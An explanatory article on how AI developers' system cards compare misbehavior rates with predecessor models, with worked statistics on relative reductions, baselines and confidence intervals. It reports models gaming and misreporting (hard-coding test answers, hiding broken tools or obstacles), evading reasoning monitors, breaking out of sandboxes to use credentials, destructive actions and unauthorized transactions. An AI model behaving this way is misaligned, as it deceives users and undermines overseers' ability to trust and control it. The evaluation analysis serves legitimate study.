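# Misbehavior rates compared with the previous model in AI system cards

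## How system cards report misbehavior

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model's capabilities and safety. Some developers call it a "model card", and the two names are interchangeable. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, uses the phrase "this model card". The developer usually runs most of the tests itself, but outside testers sometimes contribute. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior.

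Companies normally publish a card when they release the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and critics said it had broken commitments made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Google later published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the card's lateness and missing test results suggested Google had not finished safety testing before release, though he said Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until a model leaves preview. Cards have since grown longer. For Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

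Developers also use the tests internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also mentions that the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet the company's standards. Customers, journalists and outside researchers do not see this process directly. In the first days after a release, they rely heavily on the system card, and a comparison with the previous model is among the easiest findings to repeat.

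### Three misbehaviors and a rate

Reward hacking means meeting a task's scoring criteria without achieving the task's purpose. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts lists and supplies five tests. The model writes a function that recognizes the five test lists and returns the expected answers. The function passes every test but can't sort any other list. Developers sometimes look for this behavior with an impossible-task test, a coding test that no honest solution can pass. The correct response is to say that the task can't be done.

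Deception means leading a user to believe something the model has reason to think is false. For example, a model whose search tool returns only errors might respond as if it had looked up the answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists a test named "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests. For example, a model is sycophantic if it congratulates a user who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan in which costs exceed income every year.

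To measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular way, a developer runs it many times and has a grader (a program, another model or a person) decide whether each run contains the behavior as defined. If the grader finds it in *k* of *n* runs, the misbehavior rate is *k*/*n*. Some developers measure the rate on real conversations instead of test runs. Many report only the share of runs that passed, so the reader has to subtract it from one to get the misbehavior rate.

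The predecessor is the earlier model in a comparison. The absolute reduction is the predecessor's misbehavior rate minus the new model's, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by the predecessor's rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 4%, the absolute reduction is 6 percentage points and the relative reduction is 60%.

Published rates can change after release. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows that the company corrected the numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in September 2025, four months after release. Anthropic had already published the correct numbers in August, in the card for the next model.

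### Five forms of comparison

Developers report how a model's misbehavior rate compares with the previous model's in one of five forms, and readers can infer much more from some than from others.

The least detailed way to report a change is to give a relative reduction without the underlying rates. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, the company credits this work with "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". Anthropic likewise reported that its two Claude 4 models hard-coded test answers 67% and 69% less. OpenAI's figure means that for every 100 bad responses before the update, there were 20 to 35 after it, over the same amount of comparable use. Readers can't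 tell from OpenAI's sentence whether bad responses were common or rare to begin with, or whether the range reflects differences between topics, uncertainty about a single figure, or something else. The OpenAI web page that introduces the addendum also gives the percentage without a rate.

The addendum itself goes further and prints two rates side by side. OpenAI ran the August and October versions of the model on the same prompts in 13 categories, with other language models as graders, and gave each version a score for the share of responses free of disallowed content. Subtracting the scores from one gives failure rates, and from those both kinds of reduction follow. Five of the categories come out like this:

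| Category | Failure rate, August | Failure rate, October | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 46.9 | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 5.9 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.5 | 44% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | −0.8 | −12% |

The breakdown by category is far more informative than the headline range of 65% to 80%. None of the 13 categories falls within that range. The relative reduction was larger in the two categories most directly related to the update and smaller in the other eleven. The headline range must therefore come from some other measurement. OpenAI refers readers to a separate blog post for more about the work.

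OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, so a reader cannot tell whether the decline on extremism is a real change or noise. OpenAI states that it built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The August figure of 72.7% therefore means that the old model failed nearly three in four of a set of hard prompts, chosen partly because models like it were failing them. It does not mean that ChatGPT was failing nearly three in four users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. To OpenAI's credit, the addendum clearly discloses how the tests were built. It also notes that the mental health and emotional reliance tests did not exist when the August model launched, and that OpenAI ran them on it afterwards.

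System cards often compare a model's misbehavior rate with its predecessor's in words, without giving a number. Anthropic described the rate of misaligned behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as "comparably low" to that of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its overview, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, says both models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations" but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

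This wording gives the direction of the change for omitted obstacles, and for the rest it shows only that OpenAI saw no difference it thought worth putting in the overview. "Similarly" could cover an identical score or a gap of several points, and "most" excludes some tests without naming them. A model can also be similar to a predecessor that misbehaved a great deal, so Anthropic's "low" is more informative than OpenAI's "similarly", though each reader will assign it a different number. The size of the change in omitted obstacles is in the card's "Blocker Deception" section. Favorable comparisons take the same form. In its September overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" (jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals). It is unclear from the sentence alone whether "significantly" is meant in its statistical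 or its ordinary sense.

Google's cards instead report the change from an earlier model without giving either model's own score. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, has five rows, each giving the difference from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Lower is better for text safety (+1.17 percentage points), multilingual safety (−0.48) and unjustified refusals (+0.84), which are refusals of borderline but acceptable requests. Higher is better for the tone of refusals (−0.47). Image safety shows no change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, use the same format.

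A signed change gives the reader the absolute difference but not the ratio, the reverse of the bare percentage in OpenAI's addendum. If Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the text policies in 1% of tests, a rise of 1.17 points more than doubled the rate. If it broke them in 30%, the same rise was a small relative change. A fall does set a minimum for the older model's rate. Multilingual safety improved by 5.45 points between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so if the score is a rate of violations, the older model's rate on that test was at least 5.45%. The July card labels the column as percentage points but uses a plain percent sign in most of the cells, so a hurried reader could mistake −5.45% for a relative reduction.

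Text safety improved by 1.35 points in Google's July card and worsened by 1.17 in its August card. These changes can't be added to give a net gain over the two releases, because both cards include a notice that Google has since improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Google DeepMind has described a change of a little over one point in text safety as an advance when the score improved and as no real change when it worsened. In July, text safety was better by 1.35 points and multilingual safety by 5.45, and Google DeepMind wrote that the new model "outperforms" the old one on both. In August, text safety was worse by 1.17 points and three of the five rows in the table showed worse results, but Google DeepMind wrote that the new model "performs similarly". Google expects its automated scores to vary, and its reviewers read the flagged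 responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". That may well be right, but neither card has a matching statement about the gains, and a grader that produces false alarms for the new model presumably produced some for the old one.

The last form describes a level of risk in words instead of giving a rate. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, to be very low but higher than that from earlier Sonnet models. Readers have no way to check this judgment or to know how much higher the risk could have gone before "very low" became "low". That boundary matters because a phrase like this can also serve as a threshold. Unlike a misbehavior rate, a statement about risk takes severity into account. A more capable model may misbehave in a smaller share of runs and still carry more risk, because each lapse can do more damage.

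### Regressions

New models often compare badly with their predecessors, and developers publish many of these results. Besides the slip on extremism, OpenAI's October 2025 addendum reports that the updated model did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. In passages quoted by thezvi, the overview of the GPT-6.2 card reports weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust both models' refusals. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. According to i-SCOOP, a trade publication, Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash reports a slight decline in safety in languages other than English.

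The results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, are more mixed. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that, on prompts meant to resemble ordinary user traffic, the model pretended to be human more often than its predecessor and gave more overconfident answers. It was also much less likely to present partial answers as complete or to invent tool output. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the result and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz thought that a company without time to check its grader should assume the worst until it has done so.

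These results suggest that comparisons are not merely advertising. A developer that wanted only flattering numbers would not publish a table in which three of five rows got worse. The jailbreak result also shows that comparisons can be useful, since OpenAI saw that a new model did worse than an old one and acted on it. Developers can still be selective, including in which earlier model they use for comparison. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always wins, and names sycophancy as the clearest case.

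To rely on OpenAI's 65-80% figure, a reader would need to know which prompts, grader, and earlier model the company used to produce it. They would also need to know what the figure implies for ChatGPT's users, most of whom never write anything like the hard cases in a test set. Finally, they would need some idea of what rate of bad responses is acceptable when a user is in a crisis, which even a large improvement over the August model doesn't establish.

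## What a percentage reduction says and leaves out

The absolute and relative reductions both come from the same two rates. Let *p*₀ be the predecessor's misbehavior rate and *p*₁ the new model's. Then:

Absolute reduction = *p*₀ − *p*₁

Relative reduction = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀

Suppose one developer cuts a misbehavior rate from 50% to 25% and another cuts one from 0.2% to 0.1%. Both can truthfully announce a 50% reduction, but the absolute reductions are 25 percentage points and 0.1 percentage points. Over 10,000 runs, the first developer's new model misbehaves 2,500 times, down from 5,000, and the second developer's misbehaves 10 times, down from 20.

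A good reason to report the relative reduction anyway is that it may carry over from safety tests to ordinary use. Safety tests often use harder prompts than people normally write, which raises both models' rates. If the harder prompts multiply both rates by 20, the factor cancels when we divide one rate by the other, so the relative reduction is the same in ordinary use, while the absolute reduction on the test is 20 times the reduction in ordinary use. But it is a strong assumption that the factor is the same for both models. If the developer fixed the behavior mainly on prompts like those in the test, the factor is smaller for the new model, and the relative reduction in ordinary use is smaller than the test suggests.

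Relative changes also depend on whether one counts failures or successes. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, which reports that they hard-coded answers 67% and 69% less, also includes a test of plainly harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor, responded harmlessly to 98.96% of them, and Claude Opus 4 to 98.43%. The rate of harmless responses therefore fell by about half a percent, while the rate of harmful ones rose from 1.04% to 1.57%, a relative increase of 51%.

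Anthropic described this rate as "slightly higher", which is accurate in absolute terms because the difference is about half a percentage point. But the company reported the fall in reward hacking in relative terms, and doing the same for harmful responses would have put a 51% increase alongside the 67% decrease. The 51% figure would have overstated the increase in Opus 4 as released, with extra safeguards against biological misuse. With those switched on, the harmful rate was 1.24%, about 19% above the predecessor's. When the starting rate is low, a relative figure can exaggerate bad news as well as good news.

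### The Claude 4 reward-hacking table

The 67% and 69% are averages over several tests, and Anthropic printed the rates behind them, so readers can redo the calculation.

Anthropic used three kinds of test. The first was a set of difficult coding problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had tended to hack. Anthropic graded the solutions with a classifier (an automated grader) that checked for signs of hacking, and with hidden tests that checked whether the code worked beyond the cases the model had seen. The second used impossible tasks in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Each task had a concealed flaw, such as a bug in one of its tests. Anthropic ran these tasks once with a plain request and once with an added instruction to write a general solution, avoid hard-coding and report any task that could not be done. The third measured hacking in two of Anthropic's training environments.

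These are the rates for Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 as Anthropic published them in May 2025, with the relative reduction for each row:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone problems, classifier | 44% | 9% | 80% |
| Hack-prone problems, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 43% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 47% | 40% |
| Impossible tasks, instruction against hacking | 80% | 5% | 94% |
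| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 72% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Average rate | 47.2% | 15.2% | 68% |

The headline figures seem to come from the last row. Sonnet 3.7's six rates average 47.2% and Opus 4's average 15.2%, a fall of 67.8% in the average. Sonnet 4's rates average 14.3%, a fall of 69.6%. Both results are slightly above the published 67% and 69%, possibly because Anthropic dropped the decimals or worked from unrounded rates.

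Another reasonable method is to calculate the reduction for each row and average the six results, which gives 63% for Opus 4 and 66% for Sonnet 4. The two methods differ because dividing one average by the other gives more weight to the tests on which the predecessor did worst. Sonnet 3.7 hacked 80% of impossible tasks when told not to hack, so that row gets 28% of the weight. The second training environment, where Sonnet 3.7 hacked only 4% of the time, gets just over 1%.

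Both methods are valid. Dividing the averages gives the fall in total hacks if every test is run equally often. Averaging the reductions gives the fall on a typical test, but a sixth of the result then comes from the second training environment, where the published rates are rounded so coarsely that the actual reduction could be anywhere from 29% to 67%. Neither figure describes the change a programmer would notice, because programmers' work is not an equal mix of impossible tasks, hand-picked problems and Anthropic's training environments.

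The average also combines reductions ranging from 40% to 94%. The largest came from the runs in which Anthropic told the model not to hack. Without that row, the average reduction is 58% instead of 68%. It is useful to know that Opus 4 follows such an instruction and Sonnet 3.7 mostly ignores it, but this doesn't help users who don't give one.

Such a user would learn more from the row above. Despite the 67% average reduction, Opus 4 still hacked 47% of the time on impossible tasks with a plain request.

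These rates may also understate the improvement. Anthropic prints several runs of a task in which one test expects the wrong value for an integral. With the plain request, Opus 4 wrote a special case to get past the faulty test, then told the user that the expected value looked incorrect. Sonnet 3.7 special-cased all four tests and presented this as a way to ensure exact matching. A user could catch the problem from Opus 4's note but would probably miss it in Sonnet 3.7's summary. A rate that counts both runs as hacks doesn't reflect this difference.

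### The correction of September 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic revised the rates for the impossible tasks. In a footnote, it attributes the small changes in the plain-request rates to a larger sample and reports an error in Opus 4's original rate with the instruction against hacking. Sonnet 3.7's rates stayed at 78% and 80%.

| Measure | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, plain request | 47% | 51% |
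| Opus 4, instruction against hacking | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, plain request | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, instruction against hacking | 10% | 7% |
| Overall relative reduction, Opus 4 | 68% | 61% |
| Overall relative reduction, Sonnet 4 | 70% | 69% |

The last two rows repeat the ratio-of-averages calculation with each set of rates. With the May rates, the two new models seemed to have improved by nearly the same amount. With the corrected rates, Sonnet 4's reduction is about seven percentage points larger than Opus 4's. Most of the change for Opus 4 comes from a single cell in the row with the most weight.

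The correction changes the instruction's apparent effect even more. In May, the instruction appeared to cut Opus 4's hacking from 47% to 5%, a factor of 9.4. After the correction, the drop is from 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7. For Sonnet 4, the correction raised the factor from 4.5 to 7.3.

Anthropic updated the table but not the text around it. The caption still says the instruction reduced hacking "by over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5× for Sonnet 4. It also still names Opus 4 as the best performer with the instruction and suggests on that basis that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 4 now has the lower rate with the instruction. The main text still gives the figures 67% and 69%, but only the 69% matches the corrected table.

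Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, with both the old and new numbers in the footnote, and Opus 4 still beats Sonnet 3.7 on all six measures. But Anthropic did not change the headline percentage, which people repeat far more often than a cell in a table. A reader would have to recalculate the average to notice the discrepancy.

### Tests built on the predecessor's failures

Anthropic hand-picked the hack-prone problems from its training problems because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to hack them. This choice favors the newer model even if it is no better.

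Suppose two models each hack 20% of 1,000 coding problems, and whether one model hacks a problem is unrelated to whether the other does. A developer builds a test from the old model's 200 failures. The old model hacks all of them, while the new model hacks about 40, the same 20% it hacks overall. The developer reports an 80% reduction, although the two models hack equally often across the 1,000 problems. A test built from the new model's 200 failures would have shown a fivefold increase.

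Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If we pick cases because they are extreme on one measurement, they will usually be less extreme on a second measurement that is imperfectly correlated with the first. The second measurement can come from another model, as in the example, or from the same model on another day.

The second kind is easier to correct. Suppose neither model has any fixed weak spots, and each hacks any given problem with a probability of 20%. The developer runs the old model once and keeps the 200 problems that it hacked. If that first run counts as the old model's score, the score is necessarily 100%. If the developer runs the old model again on the same 200 problems, it hacks about 40, just like the new model, and the false improvement disappears. Fresh runs remove the part of the bias that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from weak spots specific to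 the old model.

This bias probably mattered less for the Claude 4 models than one might fear. Sonnet 3.7's rate on the hand-picked problems was 44% by the classifier and 23% by the hidden tests, so Anthropic was evidently not using a set that Sonnet 3.7 hacked every time. Successive Claude models presumably also share some weaknesses, which makes the bias smaller than in the imaginary example. With the corrected rates, dropping the two rows, out of six, that use the hand-picked problems lowers the reduction from 61% to 60% for Opus 4 and from 69% to 66% for Sonnet 4.

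The comparison also favored the newer models in less obvious ways, which dropping two rows doesn't fix. Anthropic developed this whole group of tests in response to Sonnet 3.7's hacking and ran them throughout the training of the Claude 4 models. The company could therefore notice and correct problems on these tests before releasing the new models, which it couldn't do for Sonnet 3.7.

The classifier may have favored the new models too. Anthropic developed its classifiers partly to catch the specific kinds of hard-coding it had seen in Sonnet 3.7. On the hand-picked problems, the classifier flagged nearly twice as many of Sonnet 3.7's solutions as the hidden tests did (44% against 23%), but fewer of Opus 4's (9% against 13%). The classifier may have been better at recognizing Sonnet 3.7's style of hacking than Opus 4's, or some of Opus 4's solutions may have failed the hidden tests because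 of honest mistakes. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the choice of grader matters, since the reduction on these problems is 80% by the classifier and 43% by the hidden tests.

It is still reasonable to test a new model on its predecessor's failures. Software engineers do much the same when they fix a bug and then rerun the case that exposed it. Problems that Sonnet 3.7 hacked are the right ones for checking whether Anthropic fixed the hacking that users had seen in that model, but not for comparing how much the two models hack in general. Readers could take a statement that hard-coding fell by 67% as an answer to the general question.

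The choice of Sonnet 3.7 as the baseline raises a similar worry. Anthropic notes that Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack was particularly pronounced compared with the model before it, an updated version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the company measured the Claude 4 models against an unusually bad release. The table has no row for Sonnet 3.5, so we don't know how much of the 32-point fall from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 only reversed an earlier increase. It would be about half if Sonnet 3.5's rates averaged 30% and all of it if they averaged 15%, but the reduction from Sonnet 3.7 would be 67% either way.

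Regression to the mean also applies here. A model's misbehavior rate depends partly on accidents of training, so an unusually bad release will tend to have a better successor even if the developer makes no special effort. Anthropic changed its training environments, adjusted its reward signals and had reviewers look for hacks. Some improvement would have been likely without these changes, and a comparison between two models can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

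### One model, four baselines

A developer with several recent models can often choose which one to use as the baseline, and that choice can affect the percentage reduction more than the new model's behavior does. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a clear example. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, the model could complete the task only by leaving the sandbox. The misbehavior rate was the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside.

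Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios. Anthropic's other models give four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 17.9 | 85% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 | 92% |

All four percentages accurately describe the same result for Mythos 5.2, so a writer could cite 92% to argue that progress was rapid or 6% to argue that it had stalled.

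The right baseline depends on the decision the reader has to make. For a company that already uses Mythos 5.1 and is considering an upgrade, the relevant figure is the 85%. Mythos 5.1 is also the most natural predecessor, since it is the previous version in the same line. The 6% is more relevant to a company choosing between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which would have almost no reason to prefer either model based on this test. The 6% also better shows whether Mythos 5.2 improved on the best that Anthropic had already achieved.

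The 92% is a fair summary of the two releases together, but it is harder to defend as a description of this release because it includes an earlier improvement. Mythos 5.1 had already cut the rate from 39% to 21%, a reduction of 46%. Successive relative reductions compound. The first release left 54% of the original rate, and the second left about 15% of that, or 8% of the original.

This also shows how relative reductions bunch together as they approach 100%. An 85% reduction leaves about 15% of the baseline's misbehavior and a 92% reduction leaves about 8%, so the second baseline was nearly twice as bad as the first, even though the two percentages look similar. Large reductions are often easier to understand as the share of the old rate that remains.

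Help Net Security gives all five rates, which is far better than a single percentage because readers can make any of these comparisons. But like the rates for OpenAI's mental health prompts, these are not estimates for ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its low rate harder to interpret.

### How much of a reduction could be chance

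The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is small enough that it may be due to chance. A model's behavior varies from run to run, so a rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. If we repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

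A relative reduction is one minus a ratio, so we need an interval for the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes its estimates lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them more nearly symmetrical. If the new model had *n*₁ runs and the old one had *n*₀, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the logarithm is approximately:

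√[ (1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀)/(*n*₀*p*₀) ]

The quantities *n*₁*p*₁ and *n*₀*p*₀ are the numbers of runs in which each model misbehaved. When rates are low, these numbers determine almost all of the uncertainty in the reduction. Even a test with thousands of runs can give an imprecise estimate of the reduction if the models misbehaved only a few dozen times.

Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs per scenario. If each model had run once in each of exactly 1,800 scenarios, the rates would correspond to about 56 bad runs for Mythos 5.2 and 59 for Opus 5.5.

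1. The ratio is 3.1/3.3 = 0.94, and its logarithm is −0.06.
2. The standard error is √(0.969/56 + 0.967/59), or about 0.18.
3. The 95% interval for the logarithm extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from −0.42 to 0.30.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.66 and 1.35.

The data therefore fit anything from a 34% reduction to a 35% increase, so the test does not establish that Mythos 5.2 escapes 6% less often than Opus 5.5. Distinguishing a difference this small from chance would take about 60,000 runs of each model.

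The evidence for the other reductions is much stronger. On the same assumptions, the interval for the reduction is 16% to 56% from Sonnet 5.5, 81% to 89% from Mythos 5.1, and 90% to 94% from Mythos 5. We can be confident that Mythos 5.2 did better than all three models on this test, and we have a good idea of how much better it did than Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.

The formula treats every run as independent, but the runs may not be, for two reasons. The models presumably faced the same scenarios, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, comparing their results on each scenario would give a narrower interval. Many of the scenarios may also be close variants of each other. In that case, 1,800 scenarios contain less information than 1,800 unrelated ones would, and the true interval is wider.

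System cards don't consistently provide what a reader needs for this calculation. The Claude 4 card, for example, gives margins of error for some tests and not for others. For the harmful-request rates, it gives ±0.30 points for Opus 4 and ±0.22 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not combine these into an interval for the relative change, but a reader can. Dividing each margin by its own rate, squaring the two results, adding them and taking the square root gives the margin on the logarithm of the ratio, here about 0.29. If these are 95% margins, Opus 4's harmful rate was somewhere between 14% and 100% higher than Sonnet 3.7's. The increase was probably real, but the test was much less precise than "51%" suggests.

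These margins also seem to reflect the similarity between prompts. Anthropic ran tens of thousands of prompts per model, in several languages. If the margins are at the 95% level, Opus 4's is about the size expected from 6,600 independent prompts, far fewer than Anthropic ran. A likely explanation is that Anthropic allowed for the overlap between a prompt and its translations.

The reward-hacking table gives no margins of error or sample sizes, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 67%. But the original sample size can be roughly estimated from the correction, in which Anthropic increased the sample for the impossible tasks and Sonnet 4's rate with a plain request rose from 45% to 51%. At rates near 50%, a chance error of six points would be typical for about 70 independent runs and unusual for more than about 280, so the first sample was probably no larger than a few hundred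 runs. With 100 runs per model, the corrected 35% reduction for Opus 4 on these tasks would have a confidence interval from 19% to 47%.

Help Net Security also gave no confidence intervals for the sandbox figures. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum omits prompt counts, so readers can't calculate intervals for its figures.

The developer already has the counts, so adding confidence intervals would take little work. They would stop readers from treating a 6% reduction on a few dozen bad runs as progress, but they would not protect against other errors. With 100 runs, for example, the 95% interval around Opus 4's original 5% would have reached only about 11%, well below the 19% Anthropic later reported.

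## How the test setup changes the rate

A confidence interval covers only the chance variation between runs of one test. The rate also depends on which tasks the developer sets, what the model is told, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and what the grader counts as misbehavior. Changing any of these can move the rate by much more than chance does. Such a change often moves the new model's rate and its predecessor's by different factors, which changes the percentage reduction.

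### The choice of tasks

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, on several tests of deception. In the coding test, the model gets a task with an obstacle it can't remove, such as missing network access. In the broken-tool test, OpenAI disables the browsing tool or makes it return errors. In the missing-image test, the model must answer questions about images OpenAI has removed. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions from outside researchers, and ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use.

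| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench, failures to abstain | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

Deception rates are higher in the missing-image test than in ordinary conversations, as expected, because a missing image gives a model an opportunity to deceive that most conversations don't. The proportional reduction from o3 to GPT-5 is also larger in the test. The test rate is 18 times the ordinary-conversation rate for o3 but only about 4 times for GPT-5.

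The likely reason is GPT-5's training. OpenAI had seen earlier reasoning models behave deceptively when coding tasks were impossible, tools were broken or inputs were missing, so it trained GPT-5 on these three kinds of task and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The three tests with the largest reductions are of the same kinds, which is good evidence that the training worked on them. The 16% reduction on AbstentionBench suggests that the benefit was smaller elsewhere, although a model that answers an unanswerable question may be mistaken rather than deceptive.

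A year later, OpenAI ran related tests on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding test uses tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty and counts false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. Astra's rate was 75% lower than Sol's. The Broken Search Tool test gives the model a task that normally requires a search, makes the search tool unavailable and counts final messages that don't mention that the tool was unavailable. Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%.

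The tests behind these results and those for GPT-5 are too different to show that deception about broken tools rose from 11% to 77.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then almost vanished. The 11% is the share of responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the 77.8% is the share that didn't mention the missing tool, which would include a correct answer from memory. OpenAI also left out the standard instructions against deception that its products give the model.

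Neither Astra test is designed to find every kind of dishonest report. A model can avoid false statements about its work and still leave out an obstacle it knows about. OpenAI reported this kind of omission as a regression in GPT-6.2.

The point at which a test begins can affect the misbehavior rate as much as the task does. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners in April 2026. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card, gives results from two tests of destructive actions. In a simulated environment, Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, a 90% reduction. Anthropic also restarted recorded coding sessions partway through and let each model continue. In this test, Mythos Preview's rate was about 15% and Opus 4.6's was between 40% and 48%, a reduction of 63% to 69%.

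A different starting point can even reverse the comparison. Outside testers found no case in which Mythos Preview compromised AI safety research unprompted. But when they started it partway through a session in which the model had already begun to compromise the research, it continued in 7% to 12% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

### Instructions and permissions

Anthropic ran its impossible-task test on the same two models with and without an instruction against hacking. It also tested reward hacking on tasks that the models carried out through a graphical interface, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. *Section 4a* gives these rates:

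| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Impossible coding, instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Graphical interface, instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% | 88% |

Reward hacking fell by 17%, 47% or 88% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, depending on the test setup. On the coding tasks, the instruction widened the gap between the models because it cut Mythos Preview's rate by almost half and Opus 4.6's by only a sixth.

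The coding rates may come from 40 runs per model, since all four are multiples of 2.5%. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% reduction runs from a 51% reduction to a 41% increase, and the interval for the 47% reduction runs from a 74% reduction to a 12% increase. The instruction's apparent effect on the comparison might then be partly due to chance.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces gave the opposite result. Astra had to use email, browsers, sales software and similar applications without causing harm such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

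| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Unauthorized transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 82% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |

Here the instructions narrowed the gap. The policy removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, presumably because Astra already did much of what the policy asks. The rates with the policy are more relevant to customers, since OpenAI gives users the policy by default. OpenAI publishes both sets of rates, which is useful because readers couldn't work out one from the other. Instructions widen the gap when the new model follows them better and narrow it when the old model has more to gain from them.

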